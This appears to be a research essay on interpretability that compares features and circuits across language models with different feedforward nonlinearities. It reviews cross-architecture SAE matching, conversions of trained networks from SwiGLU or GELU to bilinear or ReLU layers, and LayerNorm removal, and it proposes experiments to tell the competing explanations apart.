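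The negation circuit would fit this classification as conditional depletion. It reads the expected sentiment, and if there is a negation, it writes the opposite sentiment. A bilinear unit with input vectors w and v has the eigenvalues

(w·v ± |w||v|)/2

where |w| and |v| are the vectors' lengths. The eigenvalues 0.62 and −0.66 would therefore require the two vectors to have a cosine similarity of −0.03, which makes them almost perpendicular, as they are in many SwiGLU neurons. This resemblance is weak evidence, because random vectors with hundreds of entries are also nearly perpendicular. The bilinear layer may also spread the circuit over many units.

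A more direct test would be to search SwiGLU models for pairs of neurons with opposite gates that together compute a plain product, as shown earlier. Many SwiGLU models have public weights, so researchers could do this without training anything. Finding many such pairs would show that standard models build bilinear units out of gated ones, but even if researchers found none, the models could still reach the same result in another way.

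### Transformers and Mambas

The best comparison of features across architectures, *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025), involves a much larger change than a new nonlinearity. It compares Mamba-130M with the transformer Pythia-160M. Both models were trained on the same dataset and use the same tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens). Mamba models have no attention layers. They read text from left to right and carry information forward in a state, a list of numbers that they update at each token.

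Their nonlinearities differ too. Pythia has ordinary GELU layers, while each Mamba block multiplies the result of its state update by a projection passed through Swish. The models also move information between tokens differently. Pythia has 12 layers and Mamba has 24, and differences in their word embeddings give Pythia about 30 million more weights.

Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the running total after every layer of each model. They then ran both models on a million tokens and, for each Pythia feature, found the Mamba feature whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. As baselines, they compared Pythia models trained from different seeds, and SAEs trained from different seeds on the same Pythia model. They also repeated the experiment with models of 2.8 billion weights, using another version of Pythia as the second model, and the table includes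 those results.

| Comparison | Average best correlation, small models | Average best correlation, 2.8B models |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model, different SAE seeds | 0.806 | 0.878 |
| Two Pythia models | 0.725 | 0.847 |
| Pythia and Mamba | 0.681 | 0.792 |

For the small models, changing the SAE's seed lowered the average correlation from 1 to 0.806. Also changing the language model's seed lowered it by another 0.081, and changing the architecture too lowered it by another 0.044. More than 60% of Pythia's features matched features in Mamba and in the second Pythia model almost equally well, with correlations less than 0.05 apart. Random features gave averages below 0.2. Neurons matched much less well than SAE features, with an average of 0.291.

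The effect of architecture stayed small when Wang and colleagues changed the type and size of the SAEs, the strength of the sparsity penalty and the text. The gap between the Pythia–Pythia pair and the Pythia–Mamba pair was always between 0.02 and 0.055. If such a large change of architecture, including a change of nonlinearity, affects features so little, replacing SwiGLU with a bilinear layer might affect them even less. This is the strongest evidence that language models with different feedforward layers share most of their features.

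The evidence has several weaknesses, though. The Mamba search covered twice as many layers as the Pythia one, so each feature had twice as many candidates, making a good match by chance more likely. Wang and colleagues didn't compare two Mamba models, so it is unclear whether Mamba's features vary more or less between seeds. The result also depends on the direction of the search. Searching Pythia for matches to Mamba's features gave an average of 0.74, higher than the baseline for two Pythia models. Wang and colleagues attribute this to Mamba having a larger share of simple features.

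Simple features probably account for much of the agreement. The feature pairs with correlations near 1 mostly responded to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or part of a word. Any two models with the same tokenizer will probably have features like these, whatever their nonlinearities. Features with more complex meanings tended to match less closely, often with correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, even when both features in a pair seemed to represent the same idea. GPT-4o rated the features' complexity, and its ratings agreed only moderately with human experts' ratings, explaining 29% of the variance.

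The SAEs also take the running total as input, not the feedforward layers' own outputs, so a feature can match even if no feedforward layer helped compute it.

Agreement was weaker with RWKV, a partly recurrent language model. The average was 0.61 when Pythia's features were matched to RWKV's, and 0.49 in the other direction. The similarity between Pythia and Mamba may therefore not extend to every architecture.

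### A shared circuit for repeated text

Wang and colleagues also compared a circuit. If a text contains "Mrs Dalloway" and later "Mrs", a language model can predict "Dalloway" by finding the earlier "Mrs" and repeating what came next. Transformers do this mainly with two attention heads. One records the previous token at each position, so the position of "Dalloway" records that "Mrs" came before it. When "Mrs" appears again, the other head, called an induction head, finds that position and copies its token, "Dalloway".

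Wang and colleagues found Mamba's version with path patching, which replaces part of a model's activity with activity from a different text and measures the effect on the output. They replaced the state one layer at a time. Replacing it at layer 17 lowered the correct token's score by 8 to 10 points, and replacing it at any other layer lowered the score by no more than about 2. Further tests showed that a short convolution, which mixes each token with the few before it, combines the two words of the pair. The state stores the combination until the first word appears again.

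Both models use roughly the same algorithm, storing a pair of neighbouring tokens and retrieving the second when the first appears again, but they combine the pair at different positions. Mamba combines it one position late, at the token after "Dalloway", even though it could do so at "Dalloway" itself. Wang and colleagues call this the "off-by-one" pattern. They also saw it in a task about identifying who receives an object, and they do not know why it happens.

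This is good evidence that different architectures can learn similar circuits, but it reveals little about feedforward nonlinearities. The transformer's circuit consists mainly of attention heads, so it could look the same with GELU, SwiGLU or bilinear layers. The task also partly determines the algorithm, because any model that reads from left to right must link the two tokens when it first sees them and recover the link later. A circuit like the one for negation would be a better test, because the feedforward layer performs the important step and several solutions are possible.

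### Comparing the geometry of features

Matching features one by one can't show whether two models arrange them the same way. Both models could have features for months, for instance, but arrange them differently. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) compared these arrangements. They paired SAE features whose activations correlated across two models, then measured whether the paired decoder directions had a similar geometry.

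The comparison used two measures, SVCCA and RSA. SVCCA reduces each set of directions to its main dimensions, then finds the weighted combinations of those dimensions that correlate most strongly between the two sets. RSA lists the distances between all pairs of features in each model and correlates the two lists. Neither measure changes if one model's coordinates are rotated.

Features in middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B had an SVCCA score of 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings, and an RSA score of 0.195, compared with 0.0004. The main dimensions of the two feature spaces therefore matched much better than the distances between individual features. Some groups of features with related meanings matched especially well. Between two Pythia models, features for emotions scored 0.83 on SVCCA, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairs, and features for countries scored 0.72. Between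 Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B, however, country features scored only 0.39, which was not clearly better than chance.

These scores cover a selected subset of each model's features. Lan and colleagues discarded pairs that responded mostly to spaces or punctuation, pairs with no shared keyword among their top tokens, and cases where several features had the same partner. Only about 10% to 30% of pairs remained, and 7% in a comparison of two Llama models. Random pairing is also an easy baseline to beat. Beating it shows that the models have something in common, but it doesn't show whether they are as similar as two models with different seeds.

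For the question of nonlinearities, the choice of models is a bigger limitation. The main comparisons were between members of the same family, which use the same type of feedforward layer:

| Models | Feedforward nonlinearity | Other differences |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M (Wang and colleagues) | GELU and a Swish gate | token mixing, depth, embeddings |
| Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M (Lan and colleagues) | both GELU | width and depth |
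| Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B (Lan and colleagues) | both GEGLU | model generation, width and depth |
| Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B (Lan and colleagues) | both GEGLU | width and depth |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B (Lan and colleagues) | both SwiGLU | training, type and width of SAE |

Lan and colleagues compared only models with the same tokenizer, because their method correlates activations token by token. This makes it awkward to compare existing models with different nonlinearities, since they often come from different developers and use different tokenizers. A bilinear and a SwiGLU model trained for the comparison could easily use the same tokenizer.

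### What a direct comparison would need

One way to compare the models' features is to use a joint dictionary, such as a crosscoder or the Universal SAEs that Lan and colleagues mention. But crosscoders can show false differences. The penalty on decoder length is one cause, and Wang and colleagues point out another. If two models represent the same idea but respond most strongly to different examples of it, the dictionary may list two separate features. For similar reasons, Wang and colleagues could not find any feature that they were confident belonged only to Pythia or only to Mamba. A claim that bilinear models have features of their own would need the same caution.

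Riggs's published models include two that could be compared directly. Both use softmax attention, and they differ only in whether their feedforward layers are SwiGLU or bilinear. Researchers could train SAEs on the outputs of those layers and match the features as Wang and colleagues did. They would also need at least one more model of each kind for the seed baselines. This should be affordable, since Riggs spent about $500 on computing for all of the original experiments.

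## Can a trained network be converted from one nonlinearity to another?

Researchers can also test how much the nonlinearity matters by replacing it in a trained model, fine-tuning the model briefly, and checking whether it performs as well as before. If it does, its mechanisms probably did not depend on the exact shape of the original function, because brief fine-tuning is unlikely to rebuild everything the model had learned.

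Language models have recovered most of their performance after several swaps of nonlinearity, including one from SwiGLU to bilinear layers. This is good evidence that much of what a model has learned survives, but weaker evidence that its circuits do, because fine-tuning can replace one way of computing a feature with another. No published study appears to have compared a model's features or circuits before and after a change of feedforward activation.

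### Turning a SwiGLU model into a bilinear one

Pearce and colleagues converted TinyLlama-1.1B, a language model with 1.1 billion weights and SwiGLU layers. They relied on the fact that a SwiGLU unit becomes bilinear when the constant β in Swish(z) = z·sigmoid(βz) falls to 0, which leaves z/2. The experiment had four steps:

1. Start from the pretrained model and train it on FineWeb, a collection of web text.
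2. Lower β steadily from 1 to 0 over the first 120 million tokens.
3. Train the model, which is now bilinear, on another 280 million tokens.
4. Train a control on the same amount of text without changing β.

The control was necessary because TinyLlama had been trained on a different mixture of text and code, so further training on FineWeb would have changed its loss anyway.

The converted model's final loss was about 0.05 higher than the control's, which makes its perplexity about 5% higher. The gap was shrinking as training continued. Pearce and colleagues had only one GPU and tried only this schedule. They expect that a better schedule and longer training would both reduce the gap.

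The whole conversion used 400 million tokens, while TinyLlama's pretraining used 3 trillion, 7,500 times as many. The paper's 162-million-weight bilinear model is about a seventh of TinyLlama's size, yet training it from scratch took about 32 billion tokens, 80 times as many as the conversion. The converted model must therefore have kept most of what TinyLlama had learned.

The feedforward layers may have changed more than the rest of the model. Each unit computes a·Swish(b), where a is its plain projection and b is its gate input. The table shows how Swish(b), calculated from the formula, changes with β if the unit's weights stay the same.

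| β | b = −4 | b = −2 | b = 2 | b = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (ReLU) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 (TinyLlama) | −0.07 | −0.24 | 1.76 | 3.93 |
| 0.5 | −0.48 | −0.54 | 1.46 | 3.52 |
| 0 (bilinear) | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |

A gate input of −4 turns a unit almost completely off in the original model, but in the bilinear model it makes the unit as active as an input of 4 does, with the opposite sign. A bilinear unit is off only when one of its projections is close to zero. So if TinyLlama used strongly negative gate inputs to keep units off, fine-tuning had to move those inputs towards zero or find other units to cancel the unwanted output. The smaller values at positive inputs are easier to correct, since larger output weights can compensate.

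The table also suggests that a steady decline in β may not be the best schedule. At a gate input of −4, the first half of the decline changes Swish(b) by 0.4 and the second half by 1.5, so most of the disruption comes late.

This method works only for gated layers, because setting β to 0 in an ordinary feedforward layer would make it linear.

### Converting models to ReLU

Most conversions are to ReLU, to make the network faster. ReLU outputs exact zeros, and a computer can skip the multiplications that involve them. In *ReLU Strikes Back*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2023) replaced GELU in Falcon 7B and the Swish gate in Llama 7B with ReLU. Llama kept its second projection, so its layers changed from SwiGLU to ReGLU.

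Two later projects converted networks with much less training. *Stochastic activations* (Lomeli, Douze and colleagues, 2025) prepared gated models for the change by passing each negative gate input through either Swish or ReLU at random for most of training, then used only ReLU for the last 5%. *Bug or Feature²* (Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues, 2026) trained image classifiers with GELU, then fine-tuned them with ReLU for one pass through the data.

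| Source | Model | Training after the switch | Original activation | After conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirzadeh and colleagues | Falcon 7B | 30 billion tokens | 66.8% accuracy | 65.2% |
| Mirzadeh and colleagues | Llama 7B | 30 billion tokens | 68.4% accuracy | 67.1% |
| Lomeli and colleagues | 3 billion weights | 4 billion tokens | loss of 1.974 | 1.992 |
| Shvetsov and colleagues | ResNet-18 | one pass | 94.03% accuracy | 93.05% |
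| Shvetsov and colleagues | MaxViT-Tiny | one pass | 70.30% accuracy | 70.15% |

In the row for Lomeli and colleagues, the loss of 1.974 comes from a separate model that used Swish throughout. The accuracies for Falcon and Llama are averages over nine tasks. 30 billion tokens is about 3% of Llama's original training. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect the fine-tuning itself caused part of the drop. On these tasks they compared the converted models only with the originals, not with models fine-tuned on the same text without the swap, so the effect of ReLU alone is uncertain.

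These results show that replacing GELU or Swish with ReLU in a trained network usually reduces performance only slightly. But this is a much smaller change than the one made to TinyLlama. Swish(z) and ReLU(z) never differ by more than 0.28, whereas the difference between Swish(z) and z/2 grows without bound and is already 1.9 at z = −4. Successful conversions to ReLU are therefore little evidence that a bilinear layer could implement the same mechanisms.

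After conversion to ReLU, 94% of the outputs of Falcon's activation function were exactly zero, up from 1% before, as were 62% of Llama's. The distribution of inputs to the activation function had hardly shifted, so most of these inputs must already have been negative in the original networks. GELU or Swish had given many of them small outputs, which ReLU set to zero.

Shvetsov and colleagues offer an explanation for this. The outputs of ReLU, GELU and Swish are positive on average, and early in training this pushes the weights that multiply them towards negative values. The inputs to the next activation function then become more negative. They prove that this push exists for ReLU at the start of training, and observe the same drift with GELU and Swish. In most of their networks, 60% to 80% of the inputs to the activation function ended up negative. A bilinear layer's outputs are not biased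 towards positive values, so there is no clear reason to expect the drift there.

TinyLlama's quick recovery is more surprising if most of its gate inputs were negative, as Llama's were, because lowering β would then have switched many units back on. Switching units on and off may have contributed little to the model's predictions, or fine-tuning may have reorganised the layers to restore the switching by other means. The final loss is compatible with both explanations.

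Evidence that the ReLU conversions preserved mechanisms is also indirect. Mirzadeh and colleagues write that the stable distribution of inputs to the nonlinearity "may suggest" that the network's behaviour did not change. Shvetsov and colleagues infer that conversion barely changes the weights from the nearly constant share of negative inputs (for MaxViT-Tiny, 70.5% before and 74.0% after). But both measures pool all units and all examples, so neither would change if two units swapped activation patterns. A better test would be to correlate each unit's activations before and after conversion on the same examples.

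*Turbo Sparse* (2024) made a larger change, converting the language models Mistral-7B and Mixtral-47B from SwiGLU to dReLU. dReLU applies ReLU to both projections, so a unit computes ReLU(a)·ReLU(b). A unit with a = −2 and b = 2 contributed −3.5 before the conversion and contributes nothing after it. The models then trained on another 150 billion tokens, five times as many as Falcon and Llama, and recovered most of their original performance, according to *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026). With so much training, relearning is a more plausible explanation for their recovery than it is for TinyLlama's.

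Newer methods for saving computation often keep the model's original activation function. *Q-Sparse* (2024) keeps only the largest activations, and it outperformed conversion to ReLU and to dReLU in a test that trained Mistral 7B on 40 billion more tokens. *Prox* requires no training, and *SGA-Sparse* (2026) uses the existing SwiGLU gates to decide which units to skip. Research on efficiency may therefore produce fewer new examples of conversion.

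### Polynomial replacements

Researchers also convert networks to keep data private. Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to process data without decrypting it, but in most versions the computer can only add and multiply, so the network has to be a polynomial. *AutoPoly-HE* (2026) takes image transformers pretrained with GELU, replaces every GELU with a learned polynomial and trains the models further. *Power-Softmax* (2024) converts whole transformers, including their attention, after training them with a version of softmax that is easier to express as a polynomial.

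The polynomials do not always look much like the functions they replace. The survey *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (2025) describes a system called MPCFormer, which replaces GELU(x) with

0.125x² + 0.25x + 0.5

This quadratic is never below 0.375, so a unit that uses it can't turn off. At x = −4 it equals 1.5, while GELU is almost 0. If a network works well after this substitution, either it made little use of turning units off or it learned to manage without doing so. Researchers in this field mainly need accurate predictions on private data, and accuracy doesn't show which explanation is right.

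Replacing one layer at a time would be more informative. If the rest of the network stays frozen, the new layer receives the same input features as the old one and has to produce the same output features. Any difference between the two layers must then be in how they map input features to output features. Belrose and Rigg's closed-form polynomials could provide the new layer's starting weights. Whipp's bilinear replacements were too narrow to show whether a full-width bilinear layer would succeed.

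### What changed inside models without LayerNorm

The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison of mechanisms involves a different nonlinearity, LayerNorm. Most transformers use LayerNorm to rescale the vector entering a layer, by subtracting the mean of the vector's entries and dividing by their standard deviation. The division makes it nonlinear. Heimersheim removed LayerNorm from GPT-2 small with 500 million tokens of further training (*You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, 2024). Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues extended this to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion weights (*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, 2025).

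They replaced the standard deviation with a fixed number, its average over many tokens. Doing this in every LayerNorm step at once damaged the models beyond repair, so they converted the steps one at a time and fine-tuned between conversions. Like Pearce and colleagues, they also trained controls that kept the original nonlinearity. On text similar to the training data, the converted models' losses were between 0.014 and 0.067 higher than the controls'.

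Earlier research had found neurons in GPT-2 that seem to regulate how confident its predictions are, and had suggested that LayerNorm plays a part in this. Baroni and colleagues found that these "confidence neurons" were inactive in the converted models, so a mechanism that apparently depended on the nonlinearity had stopped working even though the loss hardly changed. They describe the converted models as internally similar to the originals but warn against treating them as exact substitutes.

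Pearce and colleagues expect more training to close TinyLlama's gap in loss. Baroni and colleagues expected the same for their converted models, but the gap between those models and the controls stayed roughly constant however long they trained. The nonlinearity apparently gave a small benefit that fine-tuning could not replace. The same could be true of TinyLlama's gate, although the model's gap was still shrinking when training stopped.

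The other assumption is that a model with a small average loss on familiar text also works normally on other text. On The Pile, a broader collection of text, the converted version of GPT-2 XL, the largest model, had a mean loss of 130, compared with 2.4 for the original. The median losses were close, at 1.09 and 1.01. A very small share of the sequences caused the difference, and these seem to contain symbols missing from the fine-tuning data. When Baroni and colleagues removed sequences with such symbols, the two models' losses were within 0.03 of each other. Fine-tuning had repaired the model only on text like the fine-tuning data. A bilinear conversion could fail in the same way, because the product of two large numbers is much larger than either.

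The experiment that removed LayerNorm shows that a network can recover its loss even though its mechanisms have changed. However, LayerNorm is not a feedforward activation, so removing it is not the same as replacing SwiGLU.

### Inheritance from the original model

Even if the converted TinyLlama contains the same circuits as the original, a bilinear network trained from scratch might not learn them. The converted network starts from weights learned with SwiGLU, and brief fine-tuning may leave most of them almost unchanged.

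Models fine-tuned from the same parent often stay very similar. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), a study of models that control robots, compared four models fine-tuned from one parent on different sets of tasks. In a middle layer, the cosine similarity between their average activations was at least 0.998 for every pair. In the last layer, it ranged from 0.973 to 0.992. This result fits the idea that fine-tuning leaves earlier layers mostly intact. However, average activations are a crude measure because they hide differences between individual inputs, and fine-tuning did not change the nonlinearity in any of these models.

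Converted networks may also differ from ones trained from scratch with the same nonlinearity. The 3-billion-weight model that Lomeli and colleagues switched to ReLU had a lower loss (1.992) than a model with the same design and amount of training that used ReLU throughout (2.043). Lomeli and colleagues think the second model did worse because ReLU passes no gradient for negative inputs, which makes learning harder. Switching from Swish to ReLU without the random mixture beforehand did not bring the same improvement.

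The image classifiers show a similar pattern. Shvetsov and colleagues' small feedforward network scored 51.6% after conversion from GELU to ReLU, but 46.6% when trained with ReLU from the start. MaxViT-Tiny also did slightly better after conversion (70.2% against 69.6%), while ResNet-18 did slightly worse (93.1% against 93.8%). The converted networks had some extra training, which may explain part of the gains. These scores don't compare features directly, but networks that perform differently can't be using exactly the same mechanisms.

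A converted bilinear model may carry a trace of its original nonlinearity. Reversing the signs of both input weight vectors of a bilinear unit leaves its output unchanged, so in a bilinear layer without biases, trained from random weights, positive and negative gate inputs should be equally common on average. If most of the converted TinyLlama's gate inputs were still negative, that would be left over from SwiGLU training. This would be easy to check, but it would show only that the weights had not moved far, because a bilinear unit can compute the same output with either sign of gate input.

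### How to separate the explanations

To find out what conversion does to mechanisms, researchers would need four kinds of model, with the same design and training data apart from the nonlinearity:

- a SwiGLU model, the parent
- a control, which is the parent after further training with its gate in place
- a converted model, which is the parent after conversion to bilinear layers and the same amount of further training
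- at least two bilinear models trained from scratch with different seeds

Researchers could then train SAEs on the outputs of the feedforward layers and match features by their activations. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of similarity.

| Explanation | Converted model and parent | Converted model and bilinear models from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| The nonlinearity matters little | as similar as control and parent | as similar as two bilinear models |
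| The converted model inherits mechanisms that bilinear training would not find | as similar as control and parent | less similar than two bilinear models |
| Fine-tuning replaces the parent's mechanisms with typical bilinear ones | less similar than control and parent | as similar as two bilinear models |

The control matters because the parent and the converted model share a training history, so they would probably match far better than two models from different seeds even if the conversion had changed a great deal. Comparing the converted model only with its parent could not distinguish the first explanation from the second, and comparing it only with other bilinear models could not distinguish the first from the third.

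Researchers could also run the conversion in reverse, by training a bilinear model and then raising β from 0 to 1. If the converted model mostly keeps what it learned before the conversion, it should resemble the original bilinear model more than it resembles SwiGLU models trained from scratch. If the final nonlinearity matters more, it should be closer to the SwiGLU models.

Matching features would not show that the circuits had survived. The parent and the converted model still share most of their coordinates, so a researcher could test the circuits directly. The researcher would choose an output feature that both models have, such as one that responds to negated words, and read its top eigenvectors from the converted model's interaction matrix. They would then remove those directions from the input to the same layer in the parent, the control and the converted model. If the circuit survived,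 the feature should weaken by about the same amount in all three models, and much more than when the researcher removes random directions. If it weakens only in the converted model, that model probably learned a new way to compute it during fine-tuning.

Repeating the test during the conversion would show when any change happened. If the feature's activations drop as β approaches 0 and later return with different eigenvectors, the model has relearned the computation. If the feature stays active throughout and the same input directions matter at every stage, the parent was probably already computing it almost bilinearly.
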